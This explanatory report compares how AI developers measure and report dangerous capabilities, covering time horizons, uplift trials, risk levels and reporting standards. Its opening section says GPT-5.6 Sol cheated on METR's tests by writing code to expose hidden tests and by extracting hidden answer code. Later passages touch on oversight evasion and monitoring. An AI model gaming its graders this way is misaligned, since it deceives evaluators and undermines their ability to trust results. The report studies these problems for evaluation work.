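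Sometimes the scoring rule matters more than the margin of error. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the task length (measured by how long a skilled person takes) at which a model succeeds half the time. METR found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

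| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three figures come from the same runs of the same model, yet the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* gives a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Sol is below that figure if cheating counts as failure and far above it if cheating counts as success.

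Counting cheating as failure makes sense because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, though it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for a skill that could matter in a real attack, but finding a hole in a test environment is not the same as finishing a long software project. Dropping the attempts avoids both assumptions but leaves less data. METR had no results left on several of its informative long tasks, which helps explain why the upper limit is 11,400 hours, more than five working years.

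According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's set are meant to take 16 hours or more, so a few changed results can shift a long time-horizon estimate substantially. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats. Two evaluators using the same tasks and scoring rule could therefore get different results.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that Sol was not significantly more capable than the strongest existing models on software and research tasks. When a developer's card gives only one time horizon, readers should check how often the model cheated and how the evaluator handled it.

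### Trials with human participants

A model can outscore experts on a written test and still give a beginner little help in a laboratory. Uplift trials measure that help directly by comparing what people achieve with and without the model. In the Astra card, OpenAI includes earlier laboratory trials in its evidence on biology and says further trials could change its decision to treat the model as High. Google DeepMind uses randomised trials alongside expert red-teaming, according to AI News' *Examining Google DeepMind AI bioresilience push*.

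*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial so far, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had no safety classifiers running. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how to do it.

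The main outcome was whether participants finished three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). One more success in the model group would have made the two rates almost equal. The ratio of the rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out that the models greatly raised or greatly lowered people's chances of finishing.

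Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to the models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit happens to match the one for the main outcome, but the two intervals measure different things. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they registered in advance.

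The models seem to have helped most with growing cells. Of the people with access to a model, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they finished about six days earlier. The difference falls just short of statistical significance. It becomes significant if the analysis covers only people who attended at least 35 sessions, but access to a model may have affected who kept coming, so the result for everyone is more reliable. On DNA assembly, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

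Anthropic's trial of Mythos 5.2 differs from this one in nearly every respect.

| | Hong and colleagues | Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Novices | Expert teams |
| Comparison | People with the internet only | Reports produced with an older model |
| Task | Laboratory work | Written reports |
| Outcome | Whether people finished the tasks | Graders' estimates of the time needed without the model |
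| Result | 5.2% and 6.6% | 15 days and 8.4 days |

Dividing 15 by 8.4 gives 1.8, a ratio of estimated working times for two models. It involves no control group, so it doesn't show more uplift than the laboratory trial's 0.79 or 1.42. Anthropic did run a controlled trial for Claude 4, on acquiring and planning biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues consider such trials valuable, but warn that their value is limited if outsiders can't examine the methods.

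Even when two trials are properly controlled, which model ranks higher can depend on whether developers report the ratio or the difference between success rates with and without the model. Suppose model A raises people's success rate from 5% to 10% and model B raises it from 40% to 60%. A has the larger ratio, 2.0 against 1.5, but B has the larger difference, 20 points against five. The control group's success rate also limits how large the ratio can be. When 55.3% of people succeed without a model, as in the cell-growing task, even a perfect assistant could only raise the rate by a factor of 1.8. Comparing trials therefore requires the success rates in both groups.

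Because successes are rare, a trial would need about 320 participants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. That is about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Their result also applies only to models from mid-2025. Virology scores have risen considerably since then, but nobody can tell how many extra laboratory successes that rise would produce without another trial.

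## Comparing the risk levels that developers declare

Even when two developers' scores are comparable, a reader still needs to know what each developer concluded from its results. Developers usually state this conclusion as a risk level, but each company defines its own levels, so readers can't translate one company's level into another's.

Developers can use the same label for different levels of risk. OpenAI and Microsoft both use High and Critical for biological and chemical weapons, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes their definitions side by side. A model that makes it much easier for a low-skilled person to make a known weapon is Critical on Microsoft's scale but would be High on OpenAI's. OpenAI reserves Critical for models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole engineering process without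 a person.

### Definitions for biology and cyber

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks for managing severe risks, and METR found capability thresholds in nine of them. The table covers four companies. Its Google entries follow version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI restated its two conditions for the Critical level in cybersecurity shortly before it released GPT-6 Astra. The Anthropic entries come from version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic has since replaced that version, but its newer system cards still distinguish known weapons from novel ones.

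| Level | Harm | Who gets help | How much help | Safeguards triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Known biological or chemical threats | Novices with a basic relevant background | Meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021 | Protections before release, and security during development |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Highly dangerous new threats, or regulated ones made without a person | Experts, or nobody | Enough to develop the threat, or the whole process | Protections during development, even if no release is planned |
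| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (version 2.2) | CBRN weapons | People with, for example, a science degree | Significant help | Stronger release and security standards |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 (version 2.2) | CBRN weapons, including new designs | State programmes with moderate resources | Substantial help | Stronger standards again |
| Google, CBRN Uplift Level 1 | Extra expected harm on a severe scale | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in set scenarios, compared with no generative AI | A safety case before outside release, and Security Level 2+ |
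| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | New exploits for many hardened critical systems, or new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Nobody, or someone who gives only a broad goal | The whole task | Protections during development, even if no release is planned |
| Google, Cyber Uplift Level 1 | Extra expected harm on a severe scale | Not specified | Sufficient help with high-impact attacks | A safety case before outside release, and Security Level 2+ |
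| xAI, misuse (2025) | CBRN and cyber weapons, among others | Not specified | A limit on how often the model answers restricted requests | Release only below the limit |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Security Level 2+ is Google's standard for protecting a model's weights against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state.

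The same model can be at the top of one developer's scale and the bottom of another's because the developers consider different actors. Suppose a model can help a well-funded team of virologists design a dangerous new agent but adds little for anyone else. It would meet OpenAI's definition of Critical, but it could fall below Google's only critical level for biology, which concerns actors with low to medium resources.

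OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices relative to the tools people had in 2021, while Google measures it relative to a world without generative AI. Both baselines stay fixed while public models improve. If a novice's chance of making a weapon were 1% with 2021 tools, 3% with today's public models and 4% with a new model, the new model would quadruple the chance relative to 2021 but raise it by a third relative to today. Neither company attaches a number to words such as "meaningful" or "sufficient", so two careful assessors could look at those figures and disagree about whether the model has reached a given risk level.

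xAI's framework is the odd one out. METR notes that it relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the others. In the August 2025 version, xAI's limit for release was an answer to fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. This is a test of refusals. A model with expert knowledge of virology would pass if it reliably declined to share it, whereas it might reach High at OpenAI however often it refused. A pass under xAI's rule is therefore no evidence of low capability.

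The levels also have different consequences inside each company. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even in internal use, while for misuse risks Google requires its release protections only when a model goes to outside users. A company that has to restrict its own researchers as soon as it declares a level has more reason to hesitate before declaring it. Nothing in the Astra case suggests that OpenAI hesitated. Once it judged that Astra might reach Critical, and before it had declared that the model did, it tightened its controls and paused internal work that didn't comply.

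### Reached, not ruled out and assumed

Developers may conclude that a model has reached a risk level, say that they can't rule this out, or say that they will act as if the model had reached it. These three claims sound alike in a headline.

In a passage that thezvi quotes from the system card, OpenAI says it "determined" that both GPT-6.2 models meet the Critical threshold for cyber capability. Google makes a much weaker claim about Argon. It could not rule out that the model, without mitigations, was approaching Cyber Uplift Level 1, and a model can approach a level without having reached it.

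OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as High in biology as a precaution, because the refusal-adjusted scores it relied on give only an upper bound on the model's knowledge.

A developer's claim about a model's risk level can change quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that this was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical. OpenAI did classify Astra as Critical less than a month later, but the August announcement was not enough to justify recording it that way.

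Suppose company A declares that a model has reached a risk level only when it is at least 80% sure, while company B says it can't rule out a level whenever the chance is above 5%. From the same evidence, both estimate a 30% chance that a model has the capability. A reports that the model has not reached the level, and B reports that it can't rule it out. No developer in the table states such a percentage, so readers can't adjust for differences between these thresholds.

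Some risk levels are defined by what the developer can't rule out. Google has a lower tier for "stealth and situational awareness", meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to understand where it is running. A model reaches this tier when Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control without further mitigations. Reaching this tier is therefore roughly equivalent to what is reported elsewhere as "not ruled out".

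A change of wording can also look like a change in the model. OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as High in biology in September and determined that GPT-6.2 met High in November, although scores on its own high-level biology tests had declined slightly in between. Other evidence may have made OpenAI more confident, or it may have phrased the finding differently.

### The AI research verdicts

In November 2026, OpenAI declared that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Two months earlier, in the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling of its pace of development due to AI. The companies were answering different questions, so these results don't show that OpenAI's model is better at AI research. The OpenAI entries below follow its April 2025 framework.

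| Source of the question | What the developer asks |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Does the model help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024? |
| OpenAI, Critical | Can the model fully automate AI research, or has it cut the time for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it took in 2024, for several months? |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 card | Has AI caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace of development? |
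| Google, ML R&D Acceleration Level 1 | Has use of the model made AI progress substantially faster than in the past? |
| Google, ML R&D Automation Level 1 | Can the model fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost? |

OpenAI's High risk level concerns how useful the model is to a researcher. OpenAI assessed it with five tests, including NanoGPT and PostTrainBench Lite. A model can do well on all five before anyone has used it for real research.

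Anthropic's finding is about the pace of a whole company. A capable assistant might change that pace less than expected, because it speeds up only some of the work. If a model makes a share f of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the overall pace is multiplied by:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose a model makes researchers three times as fast at half of their work. Their overall pace rises by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/3), or 1.5. To double their overall pace, the model would have to make them three times as fast at three quarters of their work. With a 1.5-fold increase, a company could reasonably declare that its model meets OpenAI's High threshold and report in the same system card that its pace of research has not doubled.

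The company's pace also depends on factors unrelated to the model, such as hiring and chip supply. If development became 2.4 times as fast, but extra staff and chips alone would have made it 1.6 times as fast, then AI accounts for a factor of only 1.5. The 1.6 is an estimate, and a different estimate could change the conclusion. In explaining its security levels, Google says it expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into workflows, not from a model alone. The same model could therefore double the pace at one company and not at another.

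The time-based part of OpenAI's Critical threshold is the closest equivalent to Anthropic's question, but it requires a fivefold speed-up, while Anthropic asks about a doubling. In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI lists tests for High self-improvement but none for Critical, so the test results don't show how far Astra is from Critical.

Google's framework contains both kinds of question. Its automation level concerns what a model can do, and its acceleration level concerns what has already happened. The acceleration level requires that a model "has been used to accelerate AI development". A new model can't have reached it, however capable it is, because nobody has had time to use it. Readers should therefore expect a negative finding on that level at launch and give it little weight.

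General capability scores don't settle the matter either, because two models can score similarly and still fall on opposite sides of a risk threshold. Mowshowitz reports in thezvi that Epoch's capability index puts GPT-6.2 Astra about level with Anthropic's Fable 5.2, a later model than Opus 5.5. On OpenAI's own version of the index, Astra is only slightly ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol, yet OpenAI placed Astra at High and Sol below High.

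OpenAI describes Astra as its first *externally released* model to meet High in self-improvement, which leaves open whether an internal model reached that level earlier. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that before widening Astra's use inside the company, OpenAI tested the model's behaviour, isolated research environments better and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models' tasks and can stop them. A forecaster who uses the November card to date this capability could place its arrival too late.

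### How developers reach a verdict

People make the final decision on a risk level by interpreting definitions that leave room for argument, not by applying a formula to test scores. Indicative thresholds on single tests are only one part of the evidence.

OpenAI used automated tests and expert-supervised work to assess GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system, and that these results led to the Critical rating. One of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical requires exploits for "many" hardened critical systems, and it takes judgement to decide whether a browser and an operating system are enough. That judgement was harder for GPT-6.2 because, according to Infobae, no model managed to attack a fully protected target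 and the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved. OpenAI's definition doesn't require success against every target, so those failures don't contradict the verdict, but a stricter company could have used them to argue for a lower level.

Developers also infer a new model's level from an older one. Google runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. For a later version, it first uses information such as the model's size and general benchmark scores to check for meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the earlier case for safety. It may also run lighter versions of its danger tests. Google could therefore describe a later Gemini model as "below the level" based mostly on tests of its predecessor, so it helps to check which model the full assessment covered.

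Saturated tests weaken negative findings most, because a developer can't use them to argue that a model is still below a risk level. The developer can then treat the model as having reached the level as a precaution, build harder tests, or rely more on expert judgement. OpenAI has done all three in different domains. In biology, it is also developing four scenarios for more detailed analysis to prepare for models that cross the Critical threshold.

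Google may use its own record of faster progress to judge whether a model is near the risk level for AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into that research than it does. It lacks comparable evidence for weapons, since an outside attacker might work harder than Google at getting dangerous biology out of a model. This approach avoids the saturation problem, but outsiders can't check the record.

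Mowshowitz argued in February 2026 that Anthropic's process was breaking down. He agreed with its decision to release Opus 4.6 under ASL-3, one of Anthropic's sets of safeguards, but doubted that the same process would reliably get the right answer for Opus 5. One of his examples is a test of whether a model can time rare harmful actions well enough to escape notice. Anthropic had failed to draw out the model's full ability, which undermined its confidence in the result, and it had no alternative test. Mowshowitz would assume that future models have the ability. That assumption is safe for a developer choosing safeguards, but it would make every later model look the same to a reader comparing them.

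### When a developer changes its own levels

A reader who follows only one company does not have to translate between scales until that company rewrites its framework. OpenAI used to have a Medium level, and METR records that o1-preview and o1-mini reached it because they could help experts with operational planning for known biological threats. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds only for High and Critical, so the current scale has no level equivalent to those models' rating.

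Anthropic changed its criterion for AI research capability. Under version 2.2 of its policy, one level applied to models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. The Opus 5.5 finding is about the pace of development, and a model could take over the entry-level work without doubling the company's pace. The negative findings from 2025 and 2026 are therefore not directly comparable.

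In its latest revision, version 3.1, Google kept the version 3.0 definition of CBRN Uplift Level 1, so readers can compare verdicts on that level across the two versions. But version 3.0 included critical levels for misalignment, and in version 3.1 Google covers the early stages of that risk with the stealth tier instead. Google also added a tier for CBRN attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm", so a model that reaches this new tier may be no more dangerous than an older one that Google reported as below every level.

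Google also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level and that its risks are acceptable, Google may move the threshold. That makes sense for a warning system, but two models that each "reached an alert threshold" may have been measured against different thresholds.

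Once a model reaches the top of a developer's scale, the declared level can't show any further growth in capability. OpenAI rates both Astra and GPT-6.2 Critical in cyber, its highest level, even though Mowshowitz reads the results as a moderate improvement between them. He suggests that OpenAI may need a fifth level.

### Attempts to bring the levels into line

METR has made the most direct comparison, by sorting the companies' policies into common elements and quoting the relevant passages together. It found that the policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The comparison helps readers find matching definitions, but METR warns that each policy is distinct and some differ substantially. METR has not produced a table for converting one company's risk levels into another's, and the definitions provide little basis for one. Anthropic and Google have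 both replaced the versions METR quotes, so parts of the comparison are out of date.

Developers also read one another's work. Google cites METR, OpenAI, Anthropic and technical reports from the Frontier Model Forum as part of the discussion that informed its framework. So far this has led most frameworks to use the same structure of levels, tests and safeguards, but developers have no risk level in common.

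Regulators have also mostly standardised the structure of developers' risk frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, but lets them choose the thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice goes further by requiring signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer has such a tier for cyber, so on its own it would not meet that requirement for Astra. Two companies could comply fully with the Code and still set their thresholds at different levels.

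There is a reasonable case for letting developers define their own risk levels. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible while understanding of the risks is still developing, and Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. If regulators had fixed one definition in 2024, every company might now be measuring the wrong thing. Different definitions also give outsiders a chance to see which ones predict real harm. Google calls its level for harmful manipulation exploratory, so it would be strange to make other developers adopt it.

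This argument justifies companies having their own definitions better than it justifies secrecy about how they apply them. A company can keep its own definition and still publish how confident it was in its conclusion, which evidence was decisive and what result would have changed that conclusion. It could also assess its model against a rival's definition, which would take little extra work once it had run its tests.

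Google writes that its protections will reduce risk to society only if all relevant companies provide similar ones. When it decides whether a release is acceptable, it may also consider whether other companies' public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, because its own model would then add less risk. To make that comparison, Google has to place a rival's model on Google's own scale, and it can't do that from the rival's declared level.

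## Standards for reporting evaluations, and how reports score against them

Many comparisons between system cards fail because a developer left out a fact, such as the rule for giving credit, the token limit or the number of attempts. A reporting standard is meant to prevent this by listing the facts that every developer should state about every test. Developers can follow one without changing their tests or sharing them with a competitor, so adopting a standard is probably the easiest way to make results more comparable.

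### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for reporting dangerous-capability evaluations, in August 2025. Most of them work at METR, SecureBio, Stanford University or GovAI, a research institute on AI governance. The group built on a checklist one of them had written for reports on CBRN tests, then revised the draft after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

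Version 1 covers only benchmarks in chemistry and biology, not red-teaming or trials with human participants. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a developer has to state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The kind of attacker the test concerns, and a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format and who or what graded the answers |
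| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards switched on, and the prompts and tools |
| Model performance | 3 | The score, its margin of error and the number of runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How many experts took the test, their qualifications and the time they had |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | The conclusion about risk, and the evidence that would have changed it |

Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives. For example, three apply to tests with human graders and three others to tests with an AI grader.

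A report earns one point for meeting a criterion in full, half a point for meeting only its minimum requirements and nothing for less. For elicitation, the minimum is a description of the prompts, the tools, the scaffold and how the evaluator combined attempts. Full credit also requires the token or time limits, the sampling settings and an account of how the evaluator designed the prompts. A developer that meets the minimum but gives no limits or settings would get half a point, although a reader could not tell whether it allowed the model as many tokens or as much time as another developer did.

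Only information in the report itself counts, because McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place. A developer that leaves out the experts' scores because they appear in the benchmark's original paper gets no credit for them. The rule would be awkward to apply to Google, whose model card and longer safety report contain different amounts of detail about the same model.

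A total score can mislead a reader who wants to compare models. Suppose two reports get the same total because each misses three criteria. The first omits all three criteria on elicitation, while the second omits a forecast of future performance, an account of internal disagreements, and how long staff had to consider the results. Only the second contains enough information to check its results against another developer's. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every applicable criterion.

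### Scores for three reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts independently scored most of the tests, but only one scored the Gemini report because they were short of time. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, deciding a few cases by majority vote. Finally, they sent their judgments to each company's safety team and considered any objections.

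The study counts 23 criteria, not 28, probably because it treats each set of alternatives as one criterion. At least one report met the minimum for 16 of the 23 on at least one test, and at least one report earned full credit for eight of those 16. No report met the minimum for the remaining seven criteria on any test.

These totals use the best example of each criterion across the three reports, so no single report achieved them. Scores for individual tests are much lower.

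| Report | Test | Criteria met at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The denominators vary because some criteria don't apply to some tests. A multiple-choice test, for instance, needs no description of its graders.

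The gap between the composite and the individual reports suggests that developers could improve a lot by copying one another. On the virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Each company left out something a competitor had published, so secrecy is unlikely to explain the omissions.

Three of the criteria that no report met are harder to satisfy. They require an example question, a full account of elicitation, and the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion about risk. Reed and colleagues think that security and commercial secrecy may explain the missing questions and elicitation details. They suggest publishing a redacted example question, which is workable, since OpenAI had published one in an earlier study. They also recommend giving the full elicitation details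 to an outside party that can vouch for them publicly.

OpenAI and Anthropic had partly met the last of these by setting thresholds for individual tests. But they didn't show how many of those thresholds a model would have to pass before the company assigned it a higher risk level. Reed and colleagues want developers to register in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk, while remaining free to revise their interpretations as they learn more.

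All three reports came out before STREAM, so their low scores don't mean that the companies ignored a standard they knew about. The scores are also too old to show which company reports best now, and nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for the 2026 system cards. There also appears to be no published version of the standard for cyber or AI research, although McCaslin and colleagues thought extending it would be fairly simple.

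OpenAI's reporting has improved in at least some respects. The GPT-6 Astra card gives the number of virology questions, the strict rule for awarding credit, the experts' mean score, and results with and without refusals. Those details would count towards several criteria, but comparing the whole card with o3's would require a full grading.

### Secrets, attestations and tiers

STREAM has a procedure for details that are too dangerous to publish. The developer gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that party in its report. The report then loses no points for omitting them. If a developer can't describe how it got a model to help with a pathogen, for example, the institute could confirm that the work followed good practice.

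The Frontier Model Forum has argued for tiered disclosure, in which who can see a detail depends on how much harm it could do. Publishing everything about a biological test could give attackers useful information or draw their attention to a method that works, but experts couldn't find mistakes in the test if nothing were published. For example, anyone might see the number of questions and the score, vetted researchers might see the questions, and only a government body might see the most dangerous answers.

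The argument is strong for pathogen names and attack plans but weak for token limits. An attestation can also assure readers of two system cards only that each developer tested its model carefully, not that both tested under the same conditions, which they need to know to compare the results. Suppose company A spent six weeks on elicitation and company B spent two. An institute could truthfully confirm that each used "appropriate" elicitation without revealing that difference.

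The institute would know whether the two companies' budgets and tools were similar, and it could say so publicly in one sentence without releasing any prompt. That sentence would help readers more than two separate assurances. STREAM doesn't require such a statement because it grades each report on its own.

### Evaluation Cards

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, instead gather results that developers, leaderboards and outside evaluators have already published, convert them to one format and show readers which facts are missing. They argue that another form would duplicate evaluators' work and that earlier forms never became widespread. McCaslin and colleagues, who are more hopeful about forms, provide a three-page template and say that many criteria need only a few sentences. The two approaches complement each other because software can't extract details, such as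 a token limit, that were never published.

The collection covers AI evaluation in general, with 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. Each result has a path that identifies the family of tests, any larger collection it belongs to, the exact benchmark, the subset of questions and the scoring rule. For example, the path for GPT-5's reported 99.4% on "MATH" shows that the score is accuracy on the advanced questions in a version called MATH-500. The same system could distinguish o3's two virology scores, 59% and 44%, which come from different scoring rules.

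Reuel and colleagues attach four signals to the results, on reproducibility, completeness of reporting, provenance (who reported the score) and comparability. The comparability signal applies when a collection has at least two reports of the same model's score on the same benchmark and metric. It flags scores that differ by more than 5% between test setups or between reporting organisations, and lists the settings that differ. In one example, the scores are 0.07 apart and the listed settings are the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the number of worked examples in the prompt.

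The 5% threshold is the same for every test and does not account for chance. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Under that assumption, two single runs of a 60-question test under identical conditions would differ by more than five percentage points over 40% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time for a 1,000-question test. A flag on a small test is therefore weak evidence that the conditions differed.

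The signal also can't compare reports on different models, such as OpenAI's on Astra and Anthropic's on Mythos, which is the comparison most readers of system cards want. It can be calculated only when at least two parties report a score for the same model on the same benchmark, and only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the collection.

Reuel and colleagues report three main findings:

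- For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. The maximum number of tokens was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%. For agent tasks, no result came with a full plan of the evaluation or its limits.
- The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that the researchers looked for. Scores were almost always present, but explanations of what they meant were rare.
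- When several organisations had reported the same metric for a model, their scores differed by more than the threshold in 94 of 181 cases, or 51.9%.

The third figure is based on only 181 cases in a collection of more than 100,000 results. Among all model-benchmark pairs reported by more than one party, 7.2% showed such a difference, though this rate may be lower because many of those pairs had no shared metric to compare. The third figure therefore doesn't show that half of all published scores would change if someone else ran the test.

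For 180 pairs reported by both developers and outside evaluators, the outside evaluators supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none. Part of that gap might come from how the collection obtains its data, because the software could miss a token limit that a developer mentions in a long PDF. Even so, a reader who relied on the public databases would not find the setting.

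*EvalCards* (2025), a separate proposal with a similar name, reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting and groups the faults they describe under reproducibility, accessibility and accountability. The review is further evidence that the problems are widespread, but it does not rate individual system cards.

### Audit Cards and the AI Safety Index

Neither approach focuses much on who did the testing or who paid for it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluation reports also cover the evaluators' identity and background, their access to the model, how the developer chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed the work. It also proposes that evaluators state when a finding expires, for example after the model is trained further. Outside evaluators have begun to set standards too, such as the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which SecureBio follows.

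Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for describing how. They averaged 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which covers selection and payment. No report scored above 1 on either of these two. Access bears directly on comparisons because it includes computing power, time and whether the safeguards were on.

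Reports from outside organisations did not consistently score higher than developers' own. Two by the UK's AISI averaged 1.25, but METR's report on o1 averaged 0.78, below the 0.89 for OpenAI's own o1 card. Four Google DeepMind documents scored from 0.56 to 1.44, so a reader can't assume that a developer's next report will be as informative as its last.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades companies' practices as well as their reporting. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas. The risk assessment area has separate indicators for dangerous-capability evaluations, the elicitation used in them, and trials with human participants, plus three indicators for outside scrutiny.

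| Company | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | C+ |
| Meta | D+ |
| xAI | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | F |

The institute ranks OpenAI slightly ahead of the others in the top group because it runs a broader set of tests and works with outside evaluators. It praises Anthropic for strong elicitation in tests of AI research and misalignment, and criticises xAI for publishing no data on AI research capability.

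These grades are a rough guide to effort, but readers can't use them to adjust a score. Panel members chose their own weights for the indicators and gave one grade for the whole area, so a reader can't tell from a C+ how good a company's elicitation was. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI released Astra. Its survey gave companies another way to describe their practices, but four of the nine, including xAI, didn't answer it.

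The evidence behind the grades is more useful for comparisons than the grades themselves. In the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) recorded that Anthropic ran its final tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the released version and did not evaluate chemical risk. A reader can use both facts to check a comparison, whatever grade the panel gave.

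### Good reporting of a bad or unequal test

A developer can get full marks under STREAM for a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using a STREAM score to judge whether a model is safe. Under Staufer and colleagues' rules, a report that admits and justifies having had no outside review similarly gets the full two points for review. This is sensible in a reporting standard because it rewards honesty, but readers still need to assess the work that a high-scoring report describes.

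Even a careful report will leave out some faults. OpenAI could have described its old protein-binding test fully and still not mentioned the "single_true" label that gave models a clue, because nobody had noticed it yet. Detailed reporting makes outsiders more likely to find such faults, but doesn't guarantee it.

Graders also have to use judgment. To limit this, McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two reports with a late draft, then rewrote the unclear criteria. Reed and colleagues, who had helped write the standard, still found some subjectivity unavoidable. People less familiar with the standard would probably disagree more, so a difference of one or two points between two companies' reports should not count for much.

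Unequal test conditions are a more basic problem, because disclosing them doesn't make the scores comparable. If one developer allows 50 million tokens per attempt and another allows one million, readers who know this can see the mismatch but can't work out what either model would have scored with the other's budget.

Reporting results under several conditions helps readers more than describing a single condition at length. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a model scores 47.3% with standard elicitation, 52.6% with more scaffolding, and 63.7% with more scaffolding, more resources and the best of five attempts. Suppose a rival model scores 55% with standard elicitation. If the first developer published only its highest score, its model would appear to lead by 8.7 percentage points. Publishing all three scores would let readers compare the models under standard elicitation,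 where the rival leads by 7.7 points.

STREAM has a criterion for reporting alternative results, but a developer can get full credit by explaining why it has none. This reduces the work of complying, which matters for teams close to a launch date. Readers could compare developers more easily if STREAM required at least one result under a shared condition that needs little compute, such as a single attempt with a stated token limit.

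### What the law requires

The European Union, California and New York require some reporting, but none of them prescribes common dangerous-capability tests or a common format for the results.

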